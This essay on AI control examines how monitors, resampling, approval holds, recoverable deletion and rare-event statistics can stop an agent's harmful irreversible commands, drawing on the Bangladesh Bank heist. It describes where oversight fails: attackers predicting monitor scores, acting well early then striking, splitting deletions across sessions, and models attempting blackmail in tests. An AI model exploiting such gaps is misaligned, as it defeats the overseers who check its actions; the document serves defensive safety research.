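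Stopping early is a more obvious risk with long programs than with single commands, since a reviewer who has read 900 harmless lines may skim the last 100. Reviewers are probably also drawn to familiar targets, so one who has learned to look for deletions could easily approve a change that shortens how long a storage service keeps deleted files.

### Does an automated monitor have the same weaknesses?

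Fatigue and impatience don't affect an automated monitor. If it scores each command separately, it treats the last command of the day the same way as the first. If it also reads the earlier part of the session, a long run of harmless commands could affect its scores, so operators should test for this.

Training can still give a monitor a high threshold for flagging commands. If harmful commands make up 1% of the training examples and every mistake counts equally, training will push the monitor towards the same threshold as the reviewer in the formula. This is easier to fix in software than in people, because developers can give more weight to the harmful examples or lower the threshold after training, and the threshold won't drift afterwards.

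Operators who investigate hundreds of false alarms and never find an attack will be tempted to raise the monitor's threshold for flagging. If they did, their decision would bring back the low-prevalence effect.

Monitors depend on familiar examples, which is the clearest weakness they share with human reviewers. A monitor that has learned from known attacks may do no better on a new kind of attack than the students did on a letter that nobody had planted.

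Planted commands are much easier to use on a monitor than on people. Operators can run thousands of them through the monitor without using up any audits, and repeat the test after every change. They can also compare the monitor's misses with those of the human auditors. If both miss the same planted commands, the auditors add less protection than one would expect from the two catch rates taken separately.

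## Does asking the model again expose a bad step?

If a monitor and an auditor share a blind spot, reviewing the same command a third time may not help much. Resampling provides a different kind of evidence by showing what else the model proposes in the same situation.

Operators can compare the proposals and audit one that stands out, or they can replace a suspicious proposal with an ordinary one without finding out why the model made it. Auditing flagged proposals uses up the audit budget, while replacement needs only computing power, which is usually easier to buy than an expert's attention.

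### How much is a second draw worth?

Suppose a harmful step appears by chance once in 100 draws. If two draws are independent, both are harmful once in 10,000 times, but the second draw only helps if the operators have some way to choose between the two. If they always ran the second proposal, they would still run a harmful step once in 100 times. The imaginary monitor with a gap of two standard deviations would pick the harmless proposal about 92% of the time when only one was harmful. If the operators ran whichever proposal the monitor scored as less suspicious, a harmful step would run about once in 600 times.

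The larger problem is that the draws may not be independent, because the 1 in 100 could be an average over very different situations. If a draw in a particular situation is harmful with probability q, two draws from that situation are both harmful with probability q². The overall probability of two harmful draws is then the average of q². If q varies between situations, this is larger than the square of the average q, by the variance of q.

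| Where the 1 in 100 comes from | Both draws harmful | Chance that a second draw repeats a harmful first one |
|---|---|---|
| Every situation produces harm in 1% of draws | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| One situation in 50 produces harm in half of draws | 1 in 200 | 50% |
| One situation in 100 produces harm in every draw | 1 in 100 | 100% |

Operators who took only one draw per situation would see the same 1 in 100 in all three cases.

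With a threshold halfway between the two bell curves, the monitor flags 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones. That produces 16,000 false alarms a day, too many to audit, but the agent could redraw each flagged step until one passed, which would take about 19,000 extra draws. If lapses are independent, this would cut the number of harmful steps that run by about 81%, far more than 100 audits spread over all actions would. But if the situation itself produces the harm, the agent would keep proposing harmful steps until one scored below the threshold. Operators should therefore limit the redraws and send the step to an auditor if none passes.

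### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Reliability engineers know this problem from N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* gives a probability model for versions that fail on the same inputs.

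Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

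Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain this, since students from both universities made each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some programmers forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a line, that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This fault made one version fail on 37 inputs, and another version with the fault failed on all 37 too. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the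 same mistakes there.

Knight and Leveson also warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and said that N-version programming could still be worthwhile, though less reliable than the theory predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracies.

A recent repeat with AI coding agents supports the original finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used the same specification and obtained 48 working programs from various combinations of agent, model and programming language. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing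 them.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But 68% of the groups never failed, so the rest must have failed on about 416 inputs each. That is very close to 419, the number of inputs in each of the three languages on which two or more programs failed together. Voting seems to have removed nearly all the mistakes that only one program made, but almost none of the widely shared ones.

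Proving that an agent's lapses are independent would be hard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures are extremely rare. If the server agent lapsed once in 100,000 draws and its lapses were independent, two draws in a row would both be harmful once in 10 billion pairs, and no company could run enough tests to check that rate.

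### Do language models repeat their mistakes?

Repeated draws from one model probably have more in common than programs by different agents. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much majority voting improved solutions that 12 models wrote to 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs gained 44% of what they would have gained if they had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was 24%, slightly lower than the 27% for groups of three.

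Varying the style of the prompt made little difference, so rewording the request is probably not an easy way to get independent samples. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allowed. This is a bad sign for using resampling to catch one-shot attacks, which may well come in unusual situations.

Models repeat some mistakes every time they are asked. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each trivia and science question and separated the mistakes that never varied from those that did. A method that looks for disagreement between answers was good at detecting the variable mistakes, but did about as well as guessing on the constant ones. Larger models made fewer variable mistakes but about as many constant ones, or slightly more.

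Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two models on and off, changing nothing else. In one comparison on mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Matches were more common with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made mistakes rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much with reasoning as without. For an agent that reasons before it acts, a bad step might be rarer but more likely to recur when operators ask again.

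Operators could instead take the second draw from a different model, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which one model kept repeating the same mistake, a model from another developer did the same on only 9.6%. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found much more overlap. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

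These two results conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers. Tan and colleagues also included questions that the other model got right.

Newer tests also suggest that models' errors overlap a lot. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

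These studies all measure mistakes, and harmful actions may behave differently. A hard question can lead many models to the same tempting wrong answer. If an agent deletes records in a momentary lapse, there may be no such shared cause, and repeated samples would be more independent than these figures suggest. But if it deletes them because it has noticed that no backup is left, it will notice the same thing in the next sample.

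### Good answers vary too

Disagreement between repeated samples is only a hint that something is wrong, because there are often several good ways to do a task. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents based on four models ten times on each of 200 research questions. On average, ten identical runs produced 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. The models got 82% to 87% right on questions where they used only one or two sequences, and still got 41% to 65% right where they used four or more.

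Mehta also found that taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but those models left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The fourth model gained about one point. Agreement did not guarantee a right answer, since on 5.5% to 10% of questions a model took nearly the same route every time and got the answer wrong.

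Operators also have to decide what counts as disagreement. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that identical runs usually chose the same tools in the same order (a consistency score of 0.87 out of 1), but varied more in the details they gave those tools (0.69). The wording of their answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time. A check that compared wording would flag almost everything, while one that compared only tool choice could miss a deletion aimed at the wrong directory. A better check would compare effects, such as which files each proposal would change.

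Resampling single steps is manageable because the agent can propose them without running them. Comparing whole plans is harder. Mehta's agents only searched a fixed set of texts, so one run couldn't affect another. An agent that changes a live database would need a separate copy of it for each run.

### What should operators do with the extra draws?

The compute needed for resampling grows in proportion to the number of draws. Three draws for each of the server agent's 100,000 daily actions would triple the compute needed to generate them. Limiting the two extra draws to the 800 irreversible actions would add only 1,600 draws, or 1.6%.

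Suppose the operators do this, and that the three draws disagree on 40% of harmless commands, roughly as often as in Mehta's experiment. Suppose also that a random lapse affects only one draw, and that the monitor still has a gap of two standard deviations. The operators can still audit 100 commands a day:

| Plan for the 800 irreversible actions | Share of random lapses stopped | Share of attacks stopped if every draw repeats them |
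|---|---|---|
| No resampling, 100 audits of the highest scores | 80% | 80% |
| 100 audits, only where draws disagree | 93% | 0% |
| 50 audits where draws disagree, 50 where they agree | 84% | 77% |
| Run the least suspicious proposal where draws disagree, 100 audits where they agree | 93% | 88% |

Auditing only the disagreements misses any attack that every draw repeats, because the draws then agree. The last plan does better because it handles disagreements by replacement and saves all the audits for the other 480 commands. It still misses some lapses, because the agent can lapse on any of the three draws and the monitor sometimes prefers the harmful proposal.

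The last plan would have a practical drawback that the table leaves out, because the least suspicious proposal is often the least useful one. An agent that needs to wipe an old server might keep listing the server's files, because listing them always looks safer than deleting them.

Resampling works much better against random lapses than against an attacker that chooses when to attack. An attacker with a firm plan decides based on the situation, which is the same on every draw, so asking again gains nothing by itself. The 88% in the table comes entirely from freeing up audits, and it would be lower if the attacker could predict the monitor's scores. If the attacker is unsure whether the moment is right, some draws may be harmless, and replacing the bad step with one of them could work. In control experiments, resampling has stopped some attacks by models that researchers had told to attack,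 which suggests that deliberate attacks don't always recur when the model is asked again.

Even a random lapse can be hard to fix by resampling if it lasts several steps. Once the agent has slipped into a hostile persona, its context includes its earlier hostile steps, so new samples may also be hostile. The operators would have to resample from a point before the lapse began.

*Thought Branches* (2025) shows how researchers can look for such a point. It took reasoning that had led models to attempt blackmail in a test scenario and regenerated the rest 100 times from each sentence. For 50 sentences of reasoning, that would take 5,000 samples, which is reasonable for investigating one alarming command but not for checking every command. Going back to that point also works only if none of the agent's later actions have taken effect.

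## How can an irreversible command be held until it is checked?

A hold keeps an agent's most dangerous steps from taking effect until someone or something has checked them. It works only if the agent can't switch it off.

### Checking before and after execution

A review that recognises 90% of harmful commands would prevent 90% of the expected damage from a one-shot attack if it happened before the commands ran, but none if it happened the next morning, when the records were already gone.

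A command has to be checked before its effects become permanent, which can be later than the moment it runs. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, a review on the second day is still in time, whereas an email has to be reviewed before it is sent because it can't be reversed afterwards. Operators can therefore delay either the command or the point at which its effects become permanent.

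### The Bangladesh Bank theft

A theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 shows how much the timing of a check matters. Hackers broke into the bank's computers and sent 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the bank's dollar reserves. The orders travelled over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. They totalled $951 million, according to a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer.

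Fortune (2016), citing an internal Bangladesh Bank document, reports that the New York Fed blocked 30 orders worth $850 million and paid five worth $101 million. One of the five went to Sri Lanka and came back. The other four went to accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines, and most of that money was never recovered.

| What happened | Orders | Amount | Share of the total |
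|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 30 | $850 million | 89% |
| Paid, then returned | 1 | $20 million | 2% |
| Paid and stolen | 4 | $81 million | 9% |
| Total | 35 | $951 million | 100% |

Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), from its lawsuit against RCBC and others, puts the loss at $81,001,662.12. The four deposits it lists add up to about $40 less, which is within rounding.

Most of the orders failed for reasons that had little to do with detecting fraud. The Fed initially rejected all 35 because they didn't name the intermediary banks that would pass the money on. The hackers added the names and resent the orders the same day. Five then went through automatically. The Fed said it had blocked the other 30 because they were flagged for a sanctions review, and that it only later judged them possibly fraudulent (Bentley, 2016, *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*).

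Das and Spicer found that the word "Jupiter" had raised the most concern. It was in the RCBC branch's address and also happened to be the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the orders called it a "total fluke" that the Fed didn't pay the full $951 million.

A spelling mistake saved only the $20 million in the Sri Lankan order, though it often gets the credit for stopping the theft. The hackers had written "fundation" instead of "foundation", and The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports that this led two banks along the route to query the order.

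The word "Jupiter" doesn't fully explain the outcome either, because the four stolen payments also contained it. The difference may be timing, since staff began flagging orders after the five payments had gone. A source close to Bangladesh Bank told Reuters that the Fed, when asked, could not say why it had paid five orders and stopped 30.

On the Friday, the Fed sent Bangladesh Bank one message querying the four payments it had already made to the Philippines and another querying the 30 it hadn't made. It was the weekend in Bangladesh, and the hackers had disabled the printer for incoming messages, so nobody there read either message until Saturday. The delay caused no loss on the 30 blocked orders, because the Fed still had the money. But according to the complaint, someone had withdrawn $22.7 million from one of the four accounts on the day the money arrived, and all four were nearly empty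 by the following Tuesday.

Ten years of effort haven't undone those four payments. In September 2025, a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC (The Financial Express, *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank*, 2025). In January 2026, a New York judge was still deciding which documents to seal in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026). In November 2026, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com reported that the investigators' report on the theft had been postponed for the hundredth time.

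### Narrow permissions and second approvals

The simplest way to hold a command is to take away the agent's permission to run it, so that someone with permission has to run it instead.

Das and Spicer report that Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 payment orders in the eight months before the theft, none of them to an individual. If the Fed had held every payment to an individual until someone at the bank confirmed it by telephone, it would have delayed no genuine payments in those eight months and would have held all four stolen ones. But this rule is chosen with hindsight, and hackers who knew about it could have opened accounts in the names of companies.

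Narrower permissions would also reduce the number of the server agent's commands that need to be held. If the agent could no longer delete backups or write to people outside the company, its irreversible actions might fall from 800 a day to 100, few enough to check every one. The permission system has to enforce the limits, because written instructions didn't prevent the deletions at Replit and PocketOS.

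Another method is to require approval from two people. The US Air Force doesn't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon, and launching a Minuteman missile requires two officers to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach. The rule works well partly because an order to launch would be extraordinary, so nobody would approve one out of habit. Someone approving 800 mostly routine commands a day could approve a dangerous one that way. If each approver stopped only one dangerous command in seven, as in Anthropic's test of its own product, two approvers with independent errors would let 73% through.

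Banks similarly require one employee to enter a large payment and another to approve it. But a second approval adds little if an attacker controls the channel both people rely on. The Fed treated the hackers' orders as genuine because SWIFT had authenticated them, then sent its questions back through the system the hackers had sabotaged. It later set up a 24-hour telephone line for account holders.

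An agent's operators should show the approver the exact command, taken from the system that will run it, instead of the agent's summary. They should cancel the approval if the command or the situation changes. For example, deleting one copy of the customer records may be safe when the approver reads the request, but disastrous a minute later if the only other copy has disappeared. The approver also shouldn't be another copy of the agent's model, which might make the same mistake or share the same aim.

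### Delays, stages and recoverable deletion

A timed delay lets a command run after a fixed period unless someone objects. Nobody has to approve harmless commands, but a harmful one will run if the person who should object doesn't see the request.

At Bangladesh Bank, a delay could easily have expired before anyone objected. The Fed received the corrected orders on Thursday, and its staff probably first read a clear warning from Bangladesh Bank when they arrived at work on Monday, about 90 hours later. A 48-hour delay would have expired on Saturday. The Fed's own review on Friday would have fallen within the delay, but it would have saved the money only if the Fed had been willing to refuse payments on suspicion alone. An irreversible command should therefore not run unless someone approves it.

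Staged execution breaks a large action into parts and checks the result of each before starting the next. If an agent has to delete 10,000 old records, it can delete them in ten batches, so a mistake destroys at most 1,000 before the first check. This protects well against errors that show up early, but it doesn't help with actions that can't be divided, such as destroying the only key to an encrypted database. An attacker could also behave well in the early stages and wait for the batch with the most valuable records.

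Recoverable deletion hides data and erases it only after a set period. It is probably the least burdensome protection for stored data, since it delays nothing and mostly just uses disk space, though privacy law sometimes requires companies to erase data promptly. The period has to be longer than it takes to notice the loss. The AI developers in the earlier intrusions took between a week and almost four months to notice what their agents had done. People usually notice a missing live database much sooner than that, but they might not notice a missing backup until they need it.

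The agent must not be able to shorten the recovery period or empty the bin itself. Otherwise, it could still erase everything at once, and the bin would protect only against accidents.

### What does a hold cost?

If each check takes five minutes, checking the server agent's 800 daily irreversible actions takes about 67 hours. Checking all 100,000 of its daily actions would take about 8,300 hours.

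| Actions checked each day | Hours of checking | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the audit budget so far) | 8.3 | About 1 |
| 800 (every irreversible action) | 67 | 8 or 9 |
| 100,000 (every action) | 8,333 | More than 1,000 |

So a large company could afford to hold every irreversible action, though no company could afford to hold all actions. The 800 might still be too many for a small firm, because checking them at $20 each would cost $58.4 million over ten years, more than the $50 million the firm in the earlier example would lose in an attack.

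At $5 a check, the cost would fall to $14.6 million, and the hold would be worth it for some types of attack but not others. Assume again that an attack comes once in ten years and that reviewers never make mistakes. Checking all 800 actions instead of the 100 most suspicious would cost an extra $12.8 million. It would save an expected $10 million against a random lapse, by raising the catch rate from 80% to 100%, and about $45 million against an attacker that picks the best of ten opportunities, where the catch rate would rise from 11% to 100%.

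A hold also slows the agent down. With eight irreversible actions in every 1,000, the agent would wait a total of 40 minutes over those 1,000 actions if a reviewer were always free. Commands arrive unevenly, so operators need some spare reviewers to prevent long queues. If nobody works at night, held commands wait until morning. This is inconvenient, but it means that an attacker gains nothing by acting while reviewers are away.

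Programs can do much of the checking. A program can often list the files that a deletion would remove and look for other copies in well under a second. Operators could then have people review only the commands that fail this check or that the program can't classify.

### When can an agent stop asking?

Ideally, the number of checks would fall over time as an agent learned which commands were safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is possible if some mistakes are irreparable.

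In each round of their model, a learner faces a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the chance that the action in round t avoids catastrophe, assuming that no catastrophe has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds is then a product:

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks add up quickly when an agent takes many irreversible actions. The server agent takes 292,000 a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe would be 0.999999^292,000, or about 75%.

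Plaut and colleagues define the learner's regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds minus the learner's chance. Most learning theory aims to bring the average regret per round close to zero, which still allows a few terrible mistakes. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

The paper's first theorem concerns a learner whose number of questions to the mentor grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that it asks in a shrinking share of them. In the worst case, this learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

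The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups. Each group has its own safe action, which can't be inferred from the safe actions in other groups. Suppose the learner faces a million rounds spread over 10,000 groups and can ask 1,000 questions. It can't ask about at least 9,000 of the groups, so it has to guess in those and is wrong about half the time. In a typical version of the construction, each wrong guess adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. The learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

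The second theorem gives a more encouraging result. Both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help can approach zero if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule that could be learned in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The learner mostly follows the rules that have best matched the mentor's answers so far. Before taking an action, it asks for help if the situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already shown it that action. Following good rules keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each one can be.

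The result needs several assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy. The learner can only become about as safe as the mentor, so the mentor has to be very safe too.
- The learner knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and this set isn't too complicated. Formally, it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means there is a limit to how many mistakes even a hostile sequence of situations can force on a good learner. A finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on complexity, is enough if the situations aren't concentrated in too narrow a range.
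- An action that the mentor considers safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and the learner can measure how similar two situations are.

Above all, the learner must follow the algorithm. The adversary in the mathematics chooses the situations and the mentor's policy but doesn't control the learner. An untrusted model trying to delete the backups would have no reason to ask first.

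Operators could get around this by having a trusted program decide when to ask a person, letting familiar commands through and holding unfamiliar ones for review. This could work well for honest mistakes and for lapses that look strange. But an attacker could choose a command that closely resembled ones people had approved before. If the program's measure of similarity ignored whether another copy of the data existed, it would not distinguish a routine deletion from one that destroyed the only copy, and the third assumption would fail.

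The share of rounds with a question may also fall very slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 10% of rounds with one feature and about 72% with ten.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to a learner that must also do useful work and whose actions permanently change the situations it meets later. They say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

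### Undo and transactions for AI agents

Database engineers have long made mistakes reversible in a different way, by grouping changes into a transaction that takes effect either completely or not at all. If a program moving $100 between two accounts crashes after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the database cancels the withdrawal. The database can undo everything in a transaction until the program commits it.

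Some processes take too long for this, because other users can't wait for days while a transaction stays open. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a process into a saga, a series of short transactions that each have a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, second and first, in that order. Cancelling a hotel booking, for instance, compensates for making it. Compensation often doesn't fully undo a step, since the hotel may charge a fee and a retracted email may already have been read.

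Researchers are adapting both ideas to AI agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as a transaction that commits only if the result meets the task's requirements and breaks no rule that must always hold. Otherwise, the system undoes the intermediate steps or compensates for them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, while keeping a memory of what went wrong.

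*Cordon* (2026) reports that undoing file changes took a median of about four milliseconds over 15 trials. In another test, refusing risky transactions shortened the average task by 7.5%, but only because the refused tasks ended early.

Undoing effects outside the agent's own workspace is much harder. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse what it has done to the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and says that undoing external effects such as payments is even rarer.

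It also matters who decides to undo an action. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool to use when its approach isn't working. That is sensible for honest errors, but an agent that is attacking wouldn't use the tool. STRATUS, a system described in *POLAR* (2026), gives the job to a separate undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken. This is safer, provided that the first agent can't alter the list. *UndoBench* (2026) tests how well agents recover from faults, separately from how well they do their tasks, but it uses simulated environments, where no mistake is really permanent.

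*POLAR*'s own method comes closer to a hold. Before a command runs, the method looks for a series of actions that would restore the current state, and it rejects the command if reversing it seems too unlikely. But it doesn't simulate everything the command would change, so it could miss side effects.

### Harmful sequences and leaked information

The main objection to holding irreversible commands is that the list of them will be incomplete. It will miss harmful sequences of commands, such as deleting one copy of the data and then the other, and it may miss information leaks.

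Transactions partly answer the first objection, because they allow the combined result to be checked before anything takes effect. If both deletions belong to one transaction, a rule requiring that at least one copy remain would stop it from committing. But an agent could delete one copy on Monday and the other on Thursday, in separate transactions. The rule would catch this only if the system counted the copies that actually existed each time, including those in places the agent had changed in earlier sessions.

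Such rules are useful because they describe the loss to prevent, not the commands that might cause it. Operators don't have to foresee every way the customer records could be lost if they can enforce a rule that one copy must always stay beyond the agent's reach. But they still have to know which losses matter, and they will probably forget some.

Labels on tools are a weaker protection. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes the standard's warning not to rely on these labels unless they come from a trusted source. Even a correct label describes the tool in general, but how dangerous the tool is to use often depends on the situation.

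Leaks are harder to deal with. *Revisable by Design* puts actions that don't change the outside world in a class that never needs undoing. This makes sense for correcting mistakes, but an agent that reads a confidential file changes nothing in the database and can still repeat the contents to someone else later. No rollback can make that person forget them. *Can You Undo It?* proposes a shared way of declaring how reversible each action is, and it explicitly covers disclosure.

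Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers face a similar difficulty, which they call the output commit problem. A computer can return to an earlier state after a fault, but it can't take back a message it has already sent. The engineers therefore keep outgoing messages in a queue until the computer will no longer need to undo the work that produced them. An agent's operators could similarly hold anything that leaves the company until a check has compared it with what the agent has read. Holding every message would slow down an agent that writes to customers all day, so they might hold only messages to new recipients or messages sent after the agent has opened confidential files. The check would also have to cover web searches and other requests that appear only to retrieve information, because the text of a request can itself contain private information.

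## What can tests show about attacks that are almost never attempted?

A company that holds its agent's irreversible commands for review may go years without seeing an attack. The agent might never attack, or it might attack so rarely that it hasn't tried yet. Years without an attack are also weak evidence that the reviewers would stop one, since they have never faced one.

The attack rate is the share of actions in which the model attempts serious harm, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. Multiplying the number of actions by both rates gives the expected number of successful attacks. The miss rate is much easier to test, because operators can plant as many fake attacks as they like, while a random sample of the agent's work may contain no real ones.

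### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a model attacks with the same probability p in every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials contain no attack is (1 − p)^n. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, and operators can rule out that p with 95% confidence. The highest p they can't rule out solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

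p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no attack, the attack rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, which is the 95% upper bound given by the statistical rule of three. At that rate, a billion actions would include about a million attacks.

The 95% confidence level means that a model with an attack rate above 0.1% would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

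The server agent takes 365 million actions in ten years. To show with 95% confidence that it would attack less than once on average in that time, its operators would need about 1.1 billion trials without an attack, or 30 years of the agent's work. In general, the test has to be about three times as long as the deployment. That is a low standard when a single attack can ruin the firm. To show that the chance of any attack during the deployment is below 5%, the operators would need a test about 58 times as long as the deployment.

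Evidence from real use has the same weakness. A year without an attack is consistent with an average of up to three attacks a year, because a model with that average would still make no attacks in 5% of years.

What counts as a trial also matters. If operators tested 3,000 actions drawn at random from the server agent's work, only about 24 would be irreversible. If one-shot attacks are possible only in those, the test has 24 trials, and the attack rate among irreversible actions could be almost 12%. Testing 3,000 irreversible actions would be much better, but the attack rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 292 attacks among the 292,000 irreversible actions the agent takes in a year.

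If one of those 3,000 trials contained an attack, the highest plausible rate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.16%. But the operators would learn more from that trial than from the other 2,999, because they would know that the rate wasn't zero and would have an example to study.

### How many planted attacks are enough?

The same formula applies to the miss rate, with planted attacks as the trials. If the safeguards catch all 50 planted attacks, the miss rate could still be 5.8%. If they catch 49, it could be 9.1%.

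| Planted attacks, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An automated monitor could get through 3,000 planted attacks quickly. Human reviewers who see 17 planted commands a day would need about six months.

Suppose the operators have tested 3,000 irreversible actions and found no attacks, and the safeguards have caught all 50 planted attacks. These results are still consistent with 292 attacks a year and a miss rate of 5.8%, or about 17 successful attacks a year. This calculation is pessimistic because it puts both rates at the top of their plausible range, but a firm that can't survive one successful attack would want a much lower number.

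The easiest way to lower the figure of 17 a year is to plant more attacks. If the safeguards caught all of 3,000 planted attacks, the figure would fall to about 0.3. To get the same reduction by testing the attack rate, the operators would need about 175,000 trials with irreversible actions and no attacks.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

The rule of three treats each trial as a yes or a no. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each trial by measuring how likely the model was to misbehave. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Two queries can both get safe answers in a test even though one has an elicitation probability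 of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion.

Much of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a deployment larger than the test will probably include queries with higher probabilities than any tested. A test of 1,000 queries shows the elicitation probabilities of the top 1% and the top 0.1%. To predict the highest probability among 100,000 queries, researchers have to extrapolate to the top 0.001%.

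Jones and colleagues do this with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow the Gumbel distribution. If the scores do too, the worst query's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

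Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to about 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst query among 100,000 would have an elicitation probability of 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, even though the test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answer.

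To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That figure fell to 72% across all the test and deployment sizes they tried. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make developers feel safe when they aren't. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the queries.

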